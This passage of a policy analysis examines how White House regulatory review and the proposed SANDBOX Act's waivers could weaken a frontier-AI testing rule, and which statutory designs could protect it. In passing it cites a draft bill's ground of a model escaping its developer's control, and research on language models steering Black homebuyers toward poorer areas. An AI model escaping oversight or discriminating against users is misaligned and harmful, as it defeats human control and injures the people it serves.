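James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform makes the most developed case against the bill in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*. He argues that the White House is moving from weakening rules for whole industries to excusing individual companies. The administration was already doing this without the bill. It set up an email address where industrial plants could ask for exemptions from limits on toxic air pollution. It also temporarily exempted the drug company Pfizer from a tariff, and Pfizer agreed to charge state Medicaid programs less for some drugs.

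Goodwin gives two reasons why conservative presidents might prefer waivers to OIRA review. First, cost-benefit analysis has become less useful for deregulation because it has increasingly supported strict rules. Second, formal repeals are slow, and a waiver can help favored companies while a repeal is still under way. OIRA's record fits the second reason, since some repeals in 2026 waited far longer than its 28-day limit. But the SANDBOX Act would not be very fast either, since a company whose application the agency denied could wait 164 days for a decision on appeal, or 194 if the agency got an extension.

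Goodwin mainly worries about corruption. When OIRA weakens a rule, every company in the industry benefits, so no single company has much reason to pay for the change. But a waiver can give one company an advantage over its rivals, and Goodwin imagines a business donating to a presidential library in the hope of getting one. He expects companies that used to lobby together to start competing for exemptions. With frontier AI this could happen quickly. If one developer could skip outside testing, the few others would have a strong reason to ask for the same exemption, and the director would find it hard to refuse them.

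Goodwin is less persuasive when he claims that the bill offers "little transparency". Companies would have to announce publicly that they were operating under a waiver. The director would give Congress the name of every company with a waiver, any known harm to the public, and the documents from applicants and agencies. OIRA discloses less about its own exchanges with agencies. He is right, though, that outsiders would have little chance to take part. The public could comment on the criteria for assessing applications but would have no right to comment on individual applications.

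The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The bill is broad, since the director could propose the repeal of any rule. But it is only partly unprecedented, because Congress has let agencies grant waivers for decades. Goodwin explains that at the EPA, OSHA and the Federal Railroad Administration, the agency head decides on waivers and the public usually gets some notice. The bill differs by letting a White House official overrule the agency on almost any subject.

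Consumer groups object mainly to the lack of protection for people who would use the products. Public Citizen argues that "public safety should never be made optional". The WGA, the screenwriters' union, published a letter pointing out that ten years is far longer than a pilot program needs. This objection is strong, since two years would be enough to test most products. Dozens of groups supported the Center for Progressive Reform's *Joint Letter to Congress Opposing the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750)*.

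The financial labs drew similar opposition. In Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to Congress* (2026), 78 groups argue that companies could use AI "without regulatory supervision, oversight, or enforcement". That claim goes too far, because regulators could still enforce the substitute plan and act against fraud and unsafe practices. The ACLU (2026) warns more specifically that lenders might no longer have to tell people about adverse decisions or consider whether a model discriminates. Common Cause and others (2026) cite research in which leading language models steered Black homebuyers toward areas with fewer economic opportunities. A well-run trial could detect such a problem, but the published reports would omit companies' names, so a rejected borrower could not learn from them whether a particular lender had caused it.

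### Which frontier AI rules a waiver could reach

Very few federal rules on frontier AI currently exist to be waived. There still appears to be no federal testing requirement, and the White House's access framework and the September 2026 pledge are voluntary, so they create no legal duty to waive. The frontier AI laws of California and New York are state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate on September 16 that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. If Congress passed the SANDBOX Act before setting such standards, the power to waive them would already be in place when they were adopted.

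Some general rules that limit what people can do with AI might be open to waiver sooner. Export rules on advanced chips may qualify, though this is disputable because export-control law has its own procedures. Federal rules on laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens may also qualify if a company uses AI to run its experiments. The agencies in charge would have strong reasons to refuse waivers, but they would have to do so in writing and on time, and the director could reverse their refusals.

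The Commerce Department's testing rule would be fully open to waiver if it were ever issued. A developer would probably not seek a waiver for a single model, because an appeal could take more than five months and the rule delays a release by only 30 days after testing. A waiver becomes attractive if it covers the developer's method of building models, and therefore every model released over the next two to ten years. The department would then be judging the safety of models that nobody had built yet. At renewal, the director could treat a large gain in capability as a material change and demand a new application, but the bill does not require this.

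A developer could seek this relief even if Congress had ordered the department to write the rule, but not if Congress had put the testing requirement in the statute itself.

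## Legal designs that protect a safety rule under central review

An executive order cannot override an act of Congress, so the wording of a statute limits what OIRA can do to a rule written under it. Congress can bar certain objections or set a deadline for review. These protections have only partly worked, and they can also shield bad rules.

### Whether cost counts

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set air quality standards that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets them. The challengers argued that a very strict standard could damage health by closing industries and impoverishing their workers. The Court agreed that this could happen, but it refused to read cost into this provision because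 Congress had dealt with cost elsewhere in the Act. It also held that Congress need not specify how much of a harm is too much. Congress could therefore probably order protection against AI catastrophes without naming an acceptable probability.

Fourteen years later, in *Michigan v. EPA*, the Court reached the opposite result when interpreting different words in the same Act. The EPA could regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary", and it had decided to do so without considering cost. The Court held that "appropriate" requires at least some attention to cost, though not a formal cost-benefit analysis. The EPA had estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year and that cutting the toxic pollutants would bring $4 million to $6 million in benefits, but the benefit estimate included only the few effects it could price. The estimated costs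 of an AI testing rule could exceed its estimated benefits by just as much, and if the statute used the word "appropriate", opponents could cite that gap to challenge the rule.

OIRA has intervened in air quality standards even though cost is excluded from setting them. In 2011 it returned a draft ozone standard written under the provision at issue in *Whitman*, and Sunstein's letter could rely on timing instead of cost.

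A law that excluded cost entirely would also be a poor fit for frontier AI. Air pollution can be cut to a level that the EPA considers safe, but an "adequate margin of safety" against an AI catastrophe might require a ban. Congress could instead write a testing requirement for developers into the statute and let the Commerce Department consider cost when choosing among test methods.

*Loper Bright* (2024), which ended judges' deference to agencies on ambiguous laws, makes precise wording in statutes more valuable. Congress can still give an agency discretion with words like "appropriate", but judges decide how far that discretion extends. The 2024 reporting proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that does not mention AI, and developers could have challenged that use of the law. A reviewer who dislikes a rule can also cite this legal risk as a reason to narrow it.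 The ruling also helps protect safeguards, because a new administration will find it harder to nullify a clear statute by reinterpreting it.

### Deadlines

Congress ordered the EPA to issue standards for underground hazardous-waste tanks by March 1, 1985. OMB began reviewing the proposal three days after the deadline. The EPA wanted to contain all leaks, while OMB wanted to prevent only those that a risk analysis could show were a threat to human health. OMB cleared the proposal on June 12, two weeks after the Environmental Defense Fund sued.

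In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia declared that OMB had no authority to delay rules under the 1984 waste law past a statutory deadline. Once the deadline has passed, OMB cannot hold the rule at all. The evidence suggested that delay was a wider problem. The EPA had sent OMB 169 rules with legal deadlines, and OMB had extended its review 86 times. The court gives an average delay of 91 days and a total of just over 311 weeks, but these figures agree only if the average covers about 24 rules. Across all 86 extensions, the average would be about 25 days.

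The remedy was much weaker than the declaration. The court accepted a schedule that would issue the rules 16 months late, even though it had called such a delay "highly irresponsible." It also refused to bar OMB from reviewing the final rule. If Epoch AI's trend continued, the best AI models would gain about 19 index points in 16 months.

Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling went. Robert Percival, who had represented the Environmental Defense Fund, argued that once an agency misses a deadline, OMB gets no additional time. Steinberg, the government's lead counsel in the case, opposed that reading in *A Response to "Rediscovering the Limits" of OMB Regulatory Review*. A later ruling on vehicle inspections, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, partly supports Percival's reading. It held that OMB review did not excuse the EPA's delay and that an agency that needs more time should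 ask Congress to change the law.

A statutory deadline still gives outsiders far more power to challenge an agency's delay in court than they would have without one. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that courts can compel only actions the law requires, and that they usually defer to agencies on timing when Congress has set no date. If Congress lets the agency decide whether to regulate, courts will dismiss a suit to force it to act.

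Congress can also specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. The 1984 waste law automatically banned the land disposal of many hazardous wastes unless the EPA set treatment standards in time. With a default like that, delay hurts the companies that would otherwise ask for it. An AI law could similarly apply a strict default test until the Commerce Department finished its own. But the default might be unworkable, and companies would be bound by it because of somebody else's delay.

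### Independent commissions after *Trump v. Slaughter*

An independent commission used to be the obvious place to put a rule that Congress wanted to protect from the White House. In 2025, Executive Order 14215 brought most commissions under OIRA review. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably fire members of dozens of similar bodies at will. The Court upheld protection for Federal Reserve governors the same day because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", but a new AI commission would have no such tradition.

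Congress could exempt an AI commission from OIRA review. That would probably achieve little, because a President who can fire the commissioners can also ask to see their draft rules.

The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority vote. Suppose a commission has five members, at most three of them from one party, and needs four votes to act. The President's party could not repeal a rule alone. If the President fired the minority members, the commission could not act, and existing rules would remain. But any two members could block a new rule, so the requirement protects whatever is already in force. The requirement would help a testing duty most if Congress itself wrote the duty and required four votes only to relax it.

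Even full independence did not guarantee strict rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down filtered vents when OIRA had no power over it.

### Disclosing what reviewers change

Disclosure lets courts, Congress and researchers see whether a reviewer weakened a rule, though it does not prevent the weakening. Compliance with disclosure requirements has been poor. GAO reported in 1998 that only about a quarter of 122 rules had complete public records of the changes made during review. For the 85 rules in its 2003 audit, the share was 45% to 62%, depending on which of the order's requirements GAO checked. The samples differ, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

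The largest gap in documentation is the period before an agency formally submits its draft. OIRA has said it can have its greatest influence then, but maintains that agencies have to document only the changes made during formal review. GAO recommended recording changes whenever they occur. OMB replied that GAO had not shown a need for more transparency.

Congress could turn the order's disclosure duties into law. The Clean Air Act already requires the EPA to publish the draft air rules it sends to OMB, along with other agencies' written comments. However, it excludes those documents from the record that judges review. A stronger law would let judges see them, but officials might then move the real negotiation to phone calls.

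### Making reviewers examine inaction

Bagley and Revesz complain that OIRA rarely looks at what agencies fail to do. Congress could address this by requiring OIRA to answer public petitions about neglected risks by a fixed date, and to consider a stricter alternative whenever it reviews a rule. The petition requirement would matter more for frontier AI, since OIRA has no testing rule to review.

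An earlier experiment suggests that inviting petitions is not enough. In 2001, OIRA asked the public to nominate rules to change or rescind. GAO reports that 44 of the 71 nominations came from the Mercatus Center, as did 14 of the 23 that OIRA made a high priority. OIRA chose Mercatus's nominations at about the same rate as everyone else's (32% and 33%), so the list leaned toward Mercatus because Mercatus had submitted most of the nominations. In 2002, OIRA also invited nominations to strengthen rules. A petition system for AI risks would similarly depend on who had the staff to write petitions, and an office that serves the President would still answer them.

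### Two drafts of a testing law

Suppose one bill authorizes the Commerce Department to require tests of frontier models "as appropriate". Another forbids developers, starting one year after enactment, from releasing a covered model until an outside laboratory has tested it. The second bill gives the department nine months to issue detailed testing methods, provides a default method in case the department misses that deadline, and requires it to use break-even analysis where it cannot estimate a probability.

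| | "As appropriate" | Fixed duty |
|---|---|---|
| Department does nothing | Courts would probably dismiss a suit | The duty starts anyway, with the default method |
| OIRA delays the rule | No testing in the meantime | Only the detailed methods are late |
| Testing costs a lot | Opponents can cite *Michigan* | Cost affects only the choice of method |
| Nobody knows the probability | A reviewer can count the benefit as zero | The department must report how much risk the rule would have to remove |
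| A developer wants a waiver | The SANDBOX Act would allow one | That bill would not reach the statutory duty |
| The test turns out to be wrong | The department can drop it | Congress may have to act |

A hostile reviewer could still weaken the rule under the revised draft by lowering the number of deaths assumed in the break-even analysis. Assuming 1,000 deaths instead of 100,000 makes the rule look 100 times harder to justify. Congress could specify the scenario in the statute, but it might choose the wrong one.

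The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, falls between the two drafts. The statute itself would require large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor within a year of enactment. It would also give the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules on what the frameworks must contain and who may assess the largest developers. Two full-length OIRA reviews and a 60-day comment period would take 240 days, so the department could meet the deadline only if OIRA finished well before its time limits. Under the reasoning in *Environmental Defense Fund*, OIRA could not use its review to delay the rules past the deadline.

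The bill's safety standard is less reassuring. A model is acceptable if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model is worth $24 billion a year to the economy, and the catastrophe would kill 100,000 people, a loss of $1.3 trillion at $13 million per life. The model would pass unless the annual chance of catastrophe exceeded

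$$\frac{\$24 \text{ billion}}{\$1.3 \text{ trillion}} \approx \frac{1}{54}$$

Few people would accept that risk if a cheap safeguard could halve it. Cost-benefit analysis normally tests whether each additional safeguard is worth its cost, and that would be a much stricter standard here.

### Who has to prove the danger

In October 2026, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. An order could last 45 days, according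 to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026).

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

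OIRA would have very little to review under this bill, because a court petition is not a rule and, Hashim reports, the department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. The safeguard could still be weak because of who bears the burden of proof. Suppose developers finish 20 models, two of them dangerous. Tests clearly expose one dangerous model but give unclear results for the other and for three harmless ones. If developers must show that a model is safe, all five are held back. If the government must prove an imminent danger, it can stop only the one that tests clearly exposed, and the other dangerous model is released. If OIRA shortened a waiting period or trimmed a reporting duty, the effect would be much smaller.

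The word "imminent" also excludes risks that would carry weight in a cost-benefit test. The benefits of the illustrative testing rule would cover its costs if it removed a 1 in 2,600 annual chance of 100,000 deaths, but a judge would be unlikely to call a danger with that probability imminent.

Anthropic had reason to want a court involved. In June the government had forced Fable 5 offline without a formal test, and the draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model. A judge could have asked officials for their evidence. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50's summary. This is faster than going to court, but it relies on the secretary's good faith. A compromise would allow a short emergency suspension and require the government to justify it in court within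 days.

The draft is also narrower than what Anthropic had publicly requested. Quartz (2026) describes a June framework in which Anthropic called for mandatory independent testing and for authority to block or delay dangerous deployments. The framework also covered AI-accelerated AI development, which is not one of the draft's three grounds for blocking a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying the draft leaves out some of what the company ultimately wants. Cimino also promised to rewrite the wording that would override state laws. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security.

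### The risk of locking in a mistake

The best argument against all these protections is that Congress may get the rule wrong. The railroad agency could do little about the cost of the train control mandate, and AI changes much faster than rail technology. LawAI, the group for which Winter and colleagues wrote, argued in comments on a California report that a computing threshold may come to cover harmless models, miss dangerous ones, or both. LawAI also noted that the final draft of SB 1047 largely lacked a way to update its requirements.

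The FRONTIER Act requires the department to review its framework rules every year and its coverage thresholds every two years. The department may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if more efficient training lets dangerous models fall below them, only Congress could bring those models back under the law.

A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless Congress renews it, forces someone to reconsider the rule. But a deadlocked Congress could let a useful safeguard expire without voting on it. That risk is reasonable for a rule whose value will become clear with experience, but not for a rule against a rare catastrophe.

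Scheduled revision avoids automatic expiry, but each revision gives OIRA another chance to delay or weaken the rule. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its air quality standards every five years. Sunstein cited that schedule when he returned the ozone draft, and the stricter limit came about four years late. An AI law could reduce this problem by keeping the old test in force until the department issues a new one, but developers might then spend years running a test that no longer detects much.
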